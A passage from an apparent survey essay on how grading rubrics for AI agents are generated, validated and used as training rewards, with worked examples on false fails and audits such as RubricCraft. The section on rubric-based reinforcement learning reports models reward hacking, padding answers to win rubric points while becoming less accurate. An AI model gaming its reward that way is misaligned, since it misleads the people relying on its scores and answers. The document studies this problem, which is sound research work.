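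The details of these measures affect how much the results can show. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, list them in a review of how researchers evaluate generated rubrics. For the wording, Hong and colleagues counted shared words and also compared *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two criteria matched if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was above 0.7. From the matches they calculated:

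- precision, the share of generated criteria that match at least one reference criterion;
- recall, the share of reference criteria that at least one generated criterion matches.

In a hypothetical example, an expert writes 10 criteria and a model writes 40. If 20 of the model's criteria match the expert's and together cover 8 of the expert's 10, the model's precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.8.

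They calculated the correlation between the two rubrics' scores over about five repositories per paper, then averaged the results over papers. A rank correlation over five items without ties can change only in steps of 0.1, so swapping two neighbouring repositories lowers a perfect 1 to 0.9. Averaging over papers smooths this out, but the figure for any one paper is rough.

Hong and colleagues found that the augmented generation settings brought scores much closer to those from the reference rubrics, and the best setting approached the human baseline. The wording of the generated rubrics improved less. They were often too fine-grained, gave scores that were too high, and adapted too little to the paper's field.

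The high scores matter because they can leave the correlation unchanged. Suppose the reference rubric gives five repositories 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and the generated rubric gives them 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every generated score is 30 points too high. Such a rubric could still rank agents, but it couldn't be used to decide whether an agent had reached a fixed level of ability. The excess detail may partly explain the high scores. If a model adds criteria for loading the data, setting a random seed and saving the output, most submissions will earn those points whatever the quality of the experiment.

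These results are more favourable than OpenAI's early experience, but the task was easier. The score was the unweighted share of checklist items met, so the models did not have to arrange the criteria in a tree or decide how much each part of the paper should count. Starace and colleagues needed a complete weighted rubric reliable enough to use without correction, and the later study does not show that a model can produce one.

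*RubricBench* reports less favourable results on shorter work. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in chat, coding, science and other areas, and people had already marked one answer in each pair as better. Zhang and colleagues chose hard cases. In some, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, or was better formatted or more confident in tone. In others, the request left requirements unstated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

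Each judge model had to pick the better answer with no rubric, a rubric it had written itself, or the human rubric. Everything else stayed the same, so differences between the two rubric conditions come from the criteria. Without rubrics, accuracy was mostly between 40% and 50%, no better than guessing. The best systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Zhang and colleagues report a 27% accuracy gap between generated and human rubrics, which extra computation did little to close. They say the models could check explicit instructions well enough but failed to identify the unstated requirements.

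Some of that gap comes from the design of the comparison. Two annotators and a senior reviewer worked on each human rubric, and the team tested some on other answers to see whether those rubrics separated good work from bad. The models' rubrics had no such review. The general-purpose judges included GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work, because the researchers selected pairs that mislead a superficial judge.

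A more elaborate way of generating rubrics did not remove the problem. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) rebuilt a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition from its published description and ran it on the same 1,147 pairs. The method collects eight sample answers to each request, proposes criteria, splits the broad ones, and discards those that overlap or favour worse answers. This took 273,232 verdicts on individual criteria, about 238 per pair, and some 24,000 other model calls. The final rubrics had about ten criteria each and identified the better answer 57.6% of the time. Writing rubrics automatically can therefore also take a lot of computation, even for requests far smaller than a PaperBench task.

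Poor criteria can also be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite a test on JudgeBench, another set of paired answers, in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with rubrics generated by a simple method. They conclude that more computation cannot correct the mismatch between models' criteria and people's. That is a strong claim to base on models this old, but both sets of results show that a generated rubric needs testing before anyone relies on it.

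Rubrics from different models may also disagree. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had language models design their own criteria for judging generated text and then apply them. The criteria were clear and suited to the task, and each model could use its own. Chen and colleagues summarise the rubrics as consistent within a model but fragmented across models, and infer that it is a mistake to generate a rubric once and have every model apply it.

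This is a problem for a benchmark like PaperBench, which keeps its rubrics fixed and expects to replace its judge as models improve. If a model wrote the criteria, replacing the judge could change the scores because the new judge may interpret the criteria differently. Using the same model as writer and judge would make the scores more consistent but not necessarily more correct, since any requirement the model omits from the rubric would also be missing from the grading.

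A model can write a sensible rubric for the wrong purpose. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), which studies the automatic marking of short answers, includes a dataset where the human rubric assessed how many scientific questions a student had asked and whether they varied. The model's rubric emphasised depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. Both are reasonable things to assess, but the teachers wanted only the first, and marking was less accurate with generated rubrics in most settings on one part of the dataset. The model would have had to be given the purpose of the exercise.

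### Whether resemblance to a human rubric shows validity

Most of this research treats the human rubric as the standard, and so do developers of rubric generators. For example, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports 9% better agreement with expert rubrics' scores than the best rival method. Using human rubrics as the standard is convenient, but it does not establish that a rubric is valid, meaning that it gives high scores to all good work and only to good work.

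Two equally valid rubrics for the same paper could have few criteria in common. But Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, count generated criteria without a close match in the human rubric as "hallucinations", and Zhang and colleagues use the same term. An important criterion that the model included but the expert forgot would therefore count as a hallucination.

Resemblance to an expert's rubric also doesn't guarantee validity. In the warehouse example, a model that copied the expert's criterion "seasonal ARIMA model fitted" would get full credit. It would get none for writing "forecast compared with a simple baseline" instead, although that may be a better test of whether the manager can trust the forecast. If developers tune a generator for resemblance, it will learn to reproduce the expert's mistakes as well as the expert's knowledge.

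Skalnes and colleagues tested how well a rubric's resemblance to an expert's predicts its usefulness. They had three models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5) generate rubrics for 105 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with expert-written rubrics. All three looked moderately good by the usual measures of wording and score agreement, with results between 0.3 and 0.75 on scales with a maximum of 1. These results depended heavily on how a match between criteria was defined. A combined measure of precision and recall was about 0.5 when a model rated how similar two criteria were, but as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to follow logically from the other.

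The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Terra answer each question and edit its answer to pass, or fail, every criterion in one rubric. They measured how the score on the other rubric changed. For passing, the measure is the net number of criteria that changed from fail to pass, divided by the number that had failed at the start. For failing, it is the net number that changed from pass to fail, divided by the number that had passed at the start.

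| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Gained 11% of the failed expert criteria with Opus 5's rubrics; no significant gain with the other two |
| Pass every expert criterion | Significant gain on Qwen's rubrics only |
| Fail every generated criterion | Lost 55–70% of the passed expert criteria |
| Fail every expert criterion | Lost 40–65% of the passed generated criteria |

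The generated rubrics could detect when an answer had become much worse, but revising an answer to satisfy them barely improved it by the experts' standard. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to train a model on generated rubrics, and the usual similarity measures did not reveal the problem.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the two kinds of edit differed greatly in size. To fail a whole rubric, GPT-5.6 Terra cut its answers to between 42% and 62% of their original length on average, and an answer that has lost half its text will fail many criteria on any rubric. But the pattern remained when the researchers made edits for one criterion at a time, which shortened the answers by only 8% when the aim was to fail. No expert criterion improved in 82–87% of cases where an edit fixed a failed generated criterion, and none got worse in 47–57% of cases where an edit made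 an answer fail a generated criterion it had passed.

The expert rubrics also had weaknesses. They gave a physician's answer a higher score than a deliberately poor one only about 60% of the time. Skalnes and colleagues therefore doubt that physicians' answers are a gold standard, but the rubrics or the method of producing poor answers could also be at fault. The expert criteria also overlapped. When an answer was changed to fail a criterion it had passed, it failed at least one other criterion 53% of the time, so an answer could lose marks twice for a single fault. These results are for short answers to health questions, and nobody has yet run the same test on work the size of a code repository.

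A more direct check is to make pieces of work whose quality is already known and see whether the rubric scores them correctly. *PPT-Eval* did this for 30 tasks. Its annotators made two to four PowerPoint files per task, completed to different degrees, and the researchers compared each file's rubric score with the level it was meant to reach. They corrected the faults they found before testing any agents. This check does not depend on another rubric, but it covers only the kinds of solution the annotators think of. Here the annotators had also revised the rubrics, so their files probably followed much the same approach as the criteria.

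## Why a rubric can favour the solution its author expected

A rubric's author writes the criteria before seeing any work, usually with a particular way of doing the task in mind. Work done that way is an *anticipated solution*. Equally good work may lose marks because it was done differently. A *false fail* is a verdict that rejects work that meets the need, and a rubric can produce false fails even when the judge applies every criterion correctly.

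### Sufficient and necessary criteria

In logical terms, Starace and colleagues made the children of each node in PaperBench jointly *sufficient* for the parent. If the parent is P and the children are C₁ to Cₙ:

if C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ, then P

This justifies giving full marks to work that passes every leaf. It does not justify deducting marks from work that fails one. For that, each child must also be *necessary* for the parent:

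if P, then C₁; if P, then C₂; and so on for every child

A condition can be sufficient without being necessary. Landing at a Paris airport is sufficient for being in Paris, but people can also arrive by train. Likewise, when there is a second way to reach the parent goal, the children that describe the first way are not necessary, and it is a mistake to deduct marks from a solution that doesn't meet them.

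The mistake goes uncorrected because nobody grades the parent goal itself. This doesn't harm a submission that passes every leaf, but when a submission fails one, the judge never checks whether it met the parent goal another way.

Making the children sufficient can also make them less likely to be necessary. The easiest way to write a sufficient set of criteria is to describe one complete solution in detail. Each added detail makes bad work less likely to pass, but it also increases the chance that some good work will lack one of the details. A rubric with a single leaf requiring an accurate forecast has the opposite problem. Every good forecast would pass, but so would an accurate forecast made by someone who had looked at the answers.

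### Two forecasts with the same score

Suppose a second agent attempts the warehouse task from the first section. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its error on the held-out year is 7%, under the 10% limit, and the rest of its work is faultless.

The boosted-tree submission fails the leaf "seasonal ARIMA model fitted". It also fails "order chosen by an information criterion", because boosted trees have no order to choose. Each of these leaves is worth 0.125 of the total, so the submission scores 0.75. The ARIMA forecast with 12% error also scored 0.75. A manager would want the forecast with 7% error, but the forecasts score equally because the two ARIMA leaves together are worth as much as the accuracy leaf, which the ARIMA forecast failed.

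Suppose the author replaces the two ARIMA leaves with one, "a model suited to seasonal data is fitted and its settings justified", and gives it their combined weight of 2. In the table, every agent is assumed to have justified its settings.

| Submission | Original rubric | Reworded rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, 8% error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARIMA, 12% error | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Boosted trees, 7% error | 0.75 | 1.00 |
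| Boosted trees, 12% error | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Under the reworded rubric, the score depends on the forecast's accuracy and no longer on the choice of model. Making the error leaf critical in the original rubric would not have achieved this, because the boosted-tree submission would then get nothing for the forecast branch and score 0.5 overall, the same as the ARIMA submission with 12% error.

The new wording moves some of the difficulty from the author to the judge. A judge can grade the original leaf by looking for an ARIMA model in the code, but grading the new one requires knowing which models suit seasonal data and what counts as a justification.

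### Four ways the preference enters

The most obvious way for an author's preference to enter a rubric is through the wording of a criterion. This happens easily when the criteria come from a reference solution. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which trains language models on rubric scores, includes a prompt for a model that writes rubrics. The prompt describes the reference answer as "an ideal response but not necessarily exhaustive", to be used only as guidance, but it also asks for "Essential" criteria covering critical facts and safety checks that a valid response cannot omit. The model therefore has to work out what every good answer must contain from a single example. The reference may also be wrong. *RubricCraft* (2026) repaired the rubrics for 19 spreadsheet tasks after comparing several solvers' attempts, and found that the reference was wrong for 11 of them.

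Weights and the number of leaves can have the same effect, even if the existing wording stays the same. Suppose the author of the original warehouse rubric adds two more leaves of weight 1 to the forecast branch, one for differencing the series (which removes its trend) and one for reporting the ARIMA coefficients. The ARIMA submission with 12% error passes both and rises from 0.75 to 0.83. The boosted-tree submission fails both and falls from 0.75 to 0.67. Neither forecast has changed, but the worse one now leads by 17 points because the author described its method in more detail.

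Omitted criteria are harder to notice. The boosted-tree report might show that demand jumps whenever a competitor runs out of stock, which could be more useful to the manager than another point of accuracy. If the rubric has no leaf for such a finding, the report gets no credit for it. This hurts unexpected solutions most, because they lose marks for the steps they skipped and gain none for what they did instead, while the rubric has leaves for most of an expected solution's merits.

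Even when a rubric is carefully worded, the judge's own expectations can lead it to favour one solution. A judge that states its expectations first, as SimpleJudge does, might read "a model suited to seasonal data" in the reworded warehouse rubric, write down that it expects seasonal ARIMA, and fail the boosted trees. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

These four causes need different fixes. An author can reword a criterion that names one method, but that will not add a missing criterion or change what the judge expects.

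### When the method is part of the task

PaperBench has a good defence against much of this criticism. A replication is supposed to follow the paper's method, so criteria about the method assess part of the task.

For example, the 32-bin leaf in the rubric for a reinforcement-learning paper requires one network to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. An agent that used 50 bins might get equally good results, but it would have tested a different method from the paper's. The parent criterion is that the agent has implemented the paper's network, which has 32 bins, so the leaf is necessary by definition. It is also fair to the agent, which has the paper and can look the number up.

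Even a leaf this precise can be slightly wrong. The formula produces 33 values, because it maps a reward of exactly 1 to 32, but 32 bins numbered from 0 end at 31. A careful programmer would put a reward of 1 in the last bin. A sensible judge would accept that, but a very literal one could fail the code for departing from the formula.

Starace and colleagues call other versions of their rubrics "no less valid", so they don't claim that every criterion is indispensable. If two rubrics for a paper are both valid and only one requires a certain detail, that detail can't be necessary, because work that passes everything in the other rubric has replicated the paper whether or not it includes the detail. We can't tell from this remark how many of PaperBench's criteria require unnecessary details, since two valid rubrics might differ only in their weights. Starace and colleagues also suggest that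 future rubrics could use dependency graphs to record which requirements depend on which others.

The defence is much weaker for open-ended work. The warehouse manager asked for a forecast and never mentioned ARIMA, so the agent could not have known that it would lose marks for its choice of model. If the manager had asked for ARIMA because the warehouse's software runs nothing else, the same leaf would be fair. A reasonable test is whether the person who wanted the work would reject it for lacking the feature. Professional conventions fall in between, because a client may expect an accountant or a lawyer to follow them without being asked.

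Open-ended work still needs some method criteria, for the same reason Chen and colleagues give for checking a model's steps. If the boosted-tree agent had trained its model on the held-out year, its 7% error would not show how well the model forecasts, and nobody could detect the fault from the error figure alone. The method criterion "Held-out year not used in fitting" would catch this fault, and every sound forecast satisfies it, whatever the model. A rubric favours the expected solution when it includes criteria that only one of several sound methods can satisfy.

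### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Teachers faced this problem long before anyone graded AI agents. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that criteria fixed in advance cannot capture everything experts value in complex student work with no single best answer, such as essays, designs and performances.

His starting point is that any list of criteria is a sample. Published lists for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had once collected more than 50 from such lists, and even that collection was incomplete. Some pieces of work will have important features that the chosen criteria don't cover. He proposes a demanding test of whether a list is good enough. Nobody should be able to find or create:

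- outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion;
- work that is strong on every criterion but not of high quality.

The test closely matches the logic of the tree. A criterion is not necessary if outstanding work can miss it, as the boosted-tree forecast does. The criteria together are not sufficient if mediocre work can meet them all.

Sadler also notes that a marker can sometimes name the quality that makes an essay exceptional, but it isn't on the list of criteria. Using this "emergent" criterion would break an implicit promise to the students, who have been told what will count. Some markers quietly raise the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches their overall opinion. An LLM judge that grades each leaf in a separate request cannot do this, which makes its grades easier to trace but removes an informal way to credit qualities the rubric omits.

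Sadler also objects to adding up the scores. A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, and it treats the criteria as independent. An expert may think that two qualities together are worth more than the sum of their values. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and a weighted sum leaves out any extra value these have. Sadler concludes that the more components a marker divides a judgement into, the harder it is to recover the overall judgement. PaperBench takes the opposite approach and divides each paper into hundreds of small requirements.

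Sadler based his account on conversations with academics and on earlier research, not on an experiment. He claims that the two kinds of judgement sometimes disagree, but does not estimate how often. He also leaves out tasks whose quality consists entirely of measurable performance, such as a computational method that users want to be correct, efficient and robust. This probably excludes much of agents' coding work, so his argument applies better to the warehouse report than to the forecast's error.

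Sadler also sets out the good reasons education researchers have for using criteria. With criteria, students know what to aim for and can see how the marker reached the grade. Markers can hold everyone to the same standard and give useful feedback more quickly. Researchers have documented faults in marking by overall impression since the 1920s. Markers get tired, drift towards leniency or severity, favour students they like, and mark an average essay down after reading several excellent ones. Sadler accepts that the weaknesses of preset criteria do not by themselves justify judging the work as a whole. He adds that the smaller judgements in a rubric probably share some of the faults of marking by overall impression.

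Another reply draws on research showing that, in some fields, simple formulas have predicted outcomes as well as experts or better, and that some still worked nearly as well with equal or even random weights. Sadler answers that these formulas used measured quantities and their predictions could be checked against real outcomes, while an essay's grade has no independent check. This answer is less convincing for agents, because some of their work can be checked independently, as when the warehouse eventually compares a sales forecast with its actual sales.

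The promise to students also matters less for agents. PaperBench hides its rubrics from the agents, so its designers could add a criterion after seeing an unexpected solution without misleading anyone. They would have to regrade earlier submissions to keep the scores comparable, which costs money but is possible with an LLM judge.

### Understated ability

False fails make agents look less capable than they are. Suppose the leaves that only the expected method can satisfy make up a share m of the total score, and an agent uses another sound method on a fraction a of the tasks. If its work is otherwise unaffected, its average score falls by a × m. With m = 0.25 and a = 0.4, the drop is 10 percentage points.

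The loss also differs between agents. Under these assumptions, an agent that deserves 92% would score 82%, below a more conventional agent that deserves and receives 85%. The rubric would therefore rank the two in the wrong order, and more tests of the same kind would not correct this. Agents that often find their own solutions would lose the most, while an agent that had memorised the authors' published code would lose little, since that code satisfies most of the method criteria.

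An understated score is a risk for a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, because the model may be closer to a dangerous capability than the benchmark indicates. False passes, which accept work that does not meet the need, raise scores instead. The net effect depends on how often each kind of error occurs, and audits of graded work give some evidence on that.

### Training on rubric scores

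Developers also use rubric scores to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An error in the rubric can then change how the model approaches tasks, as well as the grade it receives.

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, use to train agents for long tasks. The model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For the four warehouse submissions scored above, treated as one group, the advantages would be:

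| Attempt | Advantage, original rubric | Advantage, reworded rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, 8% error | +1.41 | +1 |
| ARIMA, 12% error | 0 | −1 |
| Boosted trees, 7% error | 0 | +1 |
| Boosted trees, 12% error | −1.41 | −1 |

Under the original rubric, training would not reinforce the best forecast in the group. The ARIMA attempts average +0.71 and the boosted-tree attempts average −0.71, so training would shift the model towards ARIMA. Under the reworded rubric, both methods average 0 and only accuracy matters.

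No training study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether agents trained on a rubric converge on the method its author expected, though several have measured related effects.

The closest study is *QUBRIC* (2026), which compares training on an original set of requests with training on requests designed together with their rubrics. In the original set, 67% of the criteria asked for specific facts. The model trained on that set memorised answer patterns specific to its training examples. On other examples, it increasingly ignored instructions about what not to do, and its answers grew 56% longer over training. With the redesigned requests, performance improved on every type of criterion and the answers stayed about a quarter as long. This suggests that models learn the content of over-specific criteria. But the requests changed along with the rubrics, and *QUBRIC* examined facts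 in answers, not a choice between methods.

Training on a fixed rubric may also make a model's work less varied. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model trained this way steadily lost entropy, a measure of how widely its probabilities are spread over possible outputs. The paper interprets this as a collapse towards a narrow set of outputs. Entropy stayed higher when the rubric changed during training. But a model can lose entropy by settling on one style of wording while still using several methods, so the loss doesn't establish that the model's methods became less varied.

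The evidence about omitted criteria and uneven weights is better. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some aspects of quality declined as the total rubric score rose, and that training favoured the aspects with the most criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that gained marks for listed content but became less precise, relevant and concise, qualities the rubrics barely covered. Better judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the most favourable case, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model to the original only 37.6% of the time.

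*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing particular content. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests, while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, and its answers became less accurate.

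The way scores are combined can cause a similar problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model that answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters but met neither of the two criteria physicians wrote for the case. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not make them more appropriate, and a judge from another model family ranked the models the same way. Regrouping the criteria helped. A model trained on the regrouped rubric answered the same message in 5,300 characters and met both.

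Other results suggest the opposite. Gandhi and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric cannot anticipate every way a long task can succeed or fail. They trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where unit tests can check whether the agent achieved its goal. On the standard test, the model completed 69.4% of tasks before training. It completed 81.1% after training on a fixed rubric, 82.1% with rubrics generated for each task, and 80.0% when the reward came from the unit tests. On a harder test, the fixed rubric did slightly better than the generated ones, by 60.5% to 59.3%. The generated rubrics had a clearer advantage only when the researchers also assigned credit to individual steps, which gave them a lead of 3.4 points on the standard test and 2.1 on the harder one.

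So training on a fixed rubric did no obvious harm to success rates there. However, the rubric was generic and shared by all the tasks, so it could not have prescribed a solution for any one of them. The researchers also did not record how many different methods the agents used.

A loss of variety after training also doesn't prove that the rubric caused it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through the same stages of training, ending with reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers. The last stage made one version's outputs more varied in meaning on most tasks and the other's less varied. The paper attributes the difference to how much variety each version had left when that stage began.

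A direct test would need to count methods. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) does this for competition mathematics. The researchers collected three to five human solutions to each problem and calculated the share of these distinct methods that a model found in a given number of attempts. On one problem with four known methods, a model trained to favour unusual solutions found three in 32 attempts. *EliteReplay* (2026) counts the different correct strategies in a model's samples and the share of the original model's strategies that survive training. Neither paper tests rubrics that name a method, but researchers could use their measures to do so. They could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with criteria naming the expected method and one with neutral criteria of equal weight, and compare how many sound methods each copy still used.

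## Audits of valid work that graders rejected

Auditors are more likely to notice that a criterion excludes valid work once several agents have attempted the task and their attempts differ. *RubricCraft*, a Microsoft system from October 2026, uses these differences to find and correct faults in a rubric.

### Comparing attempts to find faults

The system first has agents attempt the task. A judge then grades every attempt on every criterion and cites evidence for each verdict, which produces a grid. The researchers illustrate it with an invented task, to add a Total column to one sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. Three agents get the totals right in different ways:

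| Criterion | Attempt 1: formulas | Attempt 2: pasted numbers | Attempt 3: formulas, but restyles a header on another sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New column labelled Total | pass | pass | pass |
| Each total is correct | pass | pass | pass |
| No other sheet modified | pass | pass | depends on the judge |

A second model looks for four kinds of defect in the grid and in the attempts themselves:

- An *unfair* criterion fails attempts that do what the task asks. The model picks out criteria that many attempts fail and re-examines the evidence, to decide whether the attempt or the criterion is at fault.
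- A rubric is *incomplete* if attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers. Here the formulas will update when someone edits the sales figures and the pasted numbers won't, but both attempts get the same score.
- A *non-discriminating* criterion gets the same verdict on every attempt. This is only a warning sign, because every attempt may have met a requirement that really matters.
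- An *uncheckable* criterion can't be settled from the evidence, so the verdict may change when the judge grades the same work again. The third criterion is an example, because it doesn't say whether restyling counts as modification.

Only unfair criteria directly cause false fails. In the sales workbook, a criterion requiring the SUM function would be unfair to an agent that added the months with plus signs.

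A third model then repairs the rubric. It can reword an unfair criterion, add a missing one, replace one that can't be checked, and merge or delete criteria that don't distinguish between submissions. The system grades again with the new rubric and repeats the process until the rubric passes the checks or reaches the round limit. About 80% of first drafts needed no repair, and 99% passed within two rounds.

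The search for unfair criteria starts with those that many attempts fail, so it can miss a criterion that wrongly rejects an unforeseen solution. If nine agents pass a criterion using the expected method and a tenth fails it with a sound alternative, the criterion has a 90% pass rate and the search overlooks it.

### Results on 259 spreadsheet tasks

The researchers tested the system on SpreadsheetBench v2, a set of business spreadsheet tasks such as repairing a financial model. The benchmark's own checker compares an agent's workbook with a reference workbook cell by cell. It accepts the agent's workbook only if all target cells (those the task is about) match the reference and at least 99.8% of the other cells are unchanged.

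GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each attempted 259 tasks, producing 777 outputs. One judge graded each output twice, once with *RubricCraft*'s rubrics and once with simple rubrics that the same model had written from the task and the source workbook. Grades ranged from 0 to 4, with 3.5 or more counted as a pass and less than 3 as a fail.

| Error | Outputs | System's rubrics | Simple rubrics |
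|---|---|---|---|
| Passed an output with under 80% of target cells right | 312 | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Failed an output that the checker accepted | 190 | 0% | 2.6% |
| Failed an output with at least 95% of target cells right | 331 | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Failed an output whose only differences were outside the target cells | 37 | 2.7% | 8.1% |

The second row's apparently excellent false-fail rate is weak evidence about how a rubric treats unforeseen solutions, because the checker accepted those 190 outputs for matching the reference almost exactly. A rubric could require every choice in the reference workbook and still pass all of them.

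The third row is a little more informative. The 331 nearly complete outputs include the 190 that the checker accepted and 141 that it rejected. The system's rubrics failed 8 of the rejected outputs (5.7%), and the simple rubrics failed 17 (12.1%). Some of these failures were probably deserved, since up to 5% of the target cells in these outputs differed from the reference.

The 37 outputs in the last row come closest to valid work that differs from the reference. The percentages represent one failure under one kind of rubric and three under the other, too few to show whether the two kinds differ. If the outputs are independent, one failure in 37 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%. Some of the agents that produced these outputs may also have changed cells they should have left alone.

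One of the 37 shows how an exact comparison can reject a good edit. The task was to audit a workbook for a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mainly with borrowed money. The instructions listed "hardcoded values that should be formulas" among the faults to fix. The reference workbook had the number 0.053 typed into one cell. The agent replaced it with a link to the debt schedule, which adds 0.018 and 0.035 to get the same figure.

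The checker marked all 21 target cells correct but failed the output because 46 of 4,436 other cells did not match. The linked cell was the first mismatch it reported. The system's rubric accepted equivalent links and gave full marks. The simple rubric gave 2.3 out of 4, deducting marks mostly for other omissions that the researchers had not verified. They traced only one of the 46 mismatches in detail, so the example shows that this edit was valid but does not establish that the whole workbook was correct.

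The comparison between the two kinds of rubric is also uneven, because *RubricCraft*'s rubric writer could see how the reference workbook differed from the source and the writer of the simple rubrics could not. The repairs in this run, which drew on attempts by one model, made no measurable difference. On 105 wrong outputs from GPT-6 Astra, the repaired rubrics passed 32.1% and the unrepaired drafts passed 32.7%. The advantage over the simple rubrics therefore came from how the system wrote its first drafts.

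### Repairs prompted by several models

Attempts from three model families exposed different faults in the rubrics. When the system repaired the same drafts using attempts from all three, it changed 29 of the 259 rubrics, including 20 it had accepted unchanged when it had attempts from only one model.

Reviewer agents audited 19 of these 20 repairs by examining the cells where the solvers' answers differed from the reference workbook. They judged 11 repairs to be improvements, 4 to be regressions and 4 to be neutral. They found the reference wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. A rubric that relies on a wrong reference can fail every correct answer, whatever method produced it.

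Models can agree on a wrong answer, though, and one of the regressions made the rubric accept a mistake that all three solvers had made. On these tasks, the repaired rubrics passed 61% of 19 GPT-6 Astra outputs that differed widely from the reference, compared with 11% before the repairs. That increase came partly from correcting bad references and partly from the regressions. The reviewers were models, and the system had tested the repairs on the same outputs, so people would need to check a fresh set before relying on the proportion of improvements.

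### Criteria copied from one expert's answer

Even a correct reference can produce unfair criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues tried an extra step in their rubric generator, Rubricon. A model compared a candidate answer with an expert's answer and listed the candidate's flaws. A second model call turned any flaw the rubric did not already cover into a new criterion.

The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices. Tkachenko and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so their account is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but not of how common it is.

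Checking criteria against the answer they were derived from won't show whether they reject other valid answers. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, derives its rubrics from professionals' finished documents and requires that each criterion be verifiable against the document. This catches criteria with no basis in the professional's work, but not criteria that demand one of the professional's optional choices, because the document contains those choices. The benchmark's main comparison of people and agents uses a more general rubric for each job role, which reduces this risk.

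Tkachenko and colleagues found that the physicians' answers in HealthBench did not score highly on the physicians' own rubrics. Skalnes and colleagues also found weak results for such answers. Only a review of the failed criteria could establish whether the answers or the rubrics were at fault.

### Over-strict criteria in expert rubrics

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, describe nine ways a rubric can fail. They developed the list, called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy), over four rounds from experts' criticisms of 85 real rubrics. One of the nine is *rigidity*, where a requirement is stricter or narrower than the task itself.

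Under their rules, a criterion is rigid if it requires a particular tool, method or format when several reasonable alternatives would do, unless the person who set the task asked for it. The ARIMA criteria in the warehouse rubric are therefore rigid.

The researchers also tested whether they could detect faults from the text of a rubric, before anyone attempts the task. They took 60 expert-written rubrics for agent tasks and had a model introduce one kind of fault at a time. They then calculated 17 measures of quality for each version. One of these was the content validity ratio, which comes from research on job testing. If N experts consider a criterion and n of them call it essential:

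content validity ratio = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

The ratio runs from −1, when nobody thinks the criterion is essential, to 1, when everyone does. If four of five experts call it essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. The measure suits this problem because a rubric produces false fails when it requires an inessential feature.

Rewriting half the criteria in a rubric to be rigid lowered the average ratio by 0.87 for tasks that end in a professional document and by 0.42 for technical command-line tasks. The panel clearly reacted to rigid criteria, but it consisted of five imaginary experts played by GPT-5.5. Aich and colleagues also used a model to make the criteria too strict on purpose, and an expert's unintended preferences may be harder to notice. Because they added the rigidity themselves, their experiment does not measure how common it is in ordinary rubrics.

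The weights did show a naturally occurring fault. In 10 of the 48 original rubrics that could be scored this way, the more heavily weighted criteria tended to be the ones the simulated panel thought less essential, so this finding also depends on that panel.

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied an earlier version of the taxonomy to HealthBench Professional, a benchmark with 1,135 physician-written criteria. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the criteria as "misaligned or rigid", a category that also includes criteria that assess the wrong thing. The share flagged by a majority of five models was 55.9%.

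These figures are probably unreliable, because the five models agreed poorly about which criteria were faulty (average Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault) and no physician checked the flags. Aich and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each of their rubrics. It classified unaltered rubrics as sound only 18% of the time. Some of those rubrics may have had real faults, but a model told to look for faults also seems likely to report too many.

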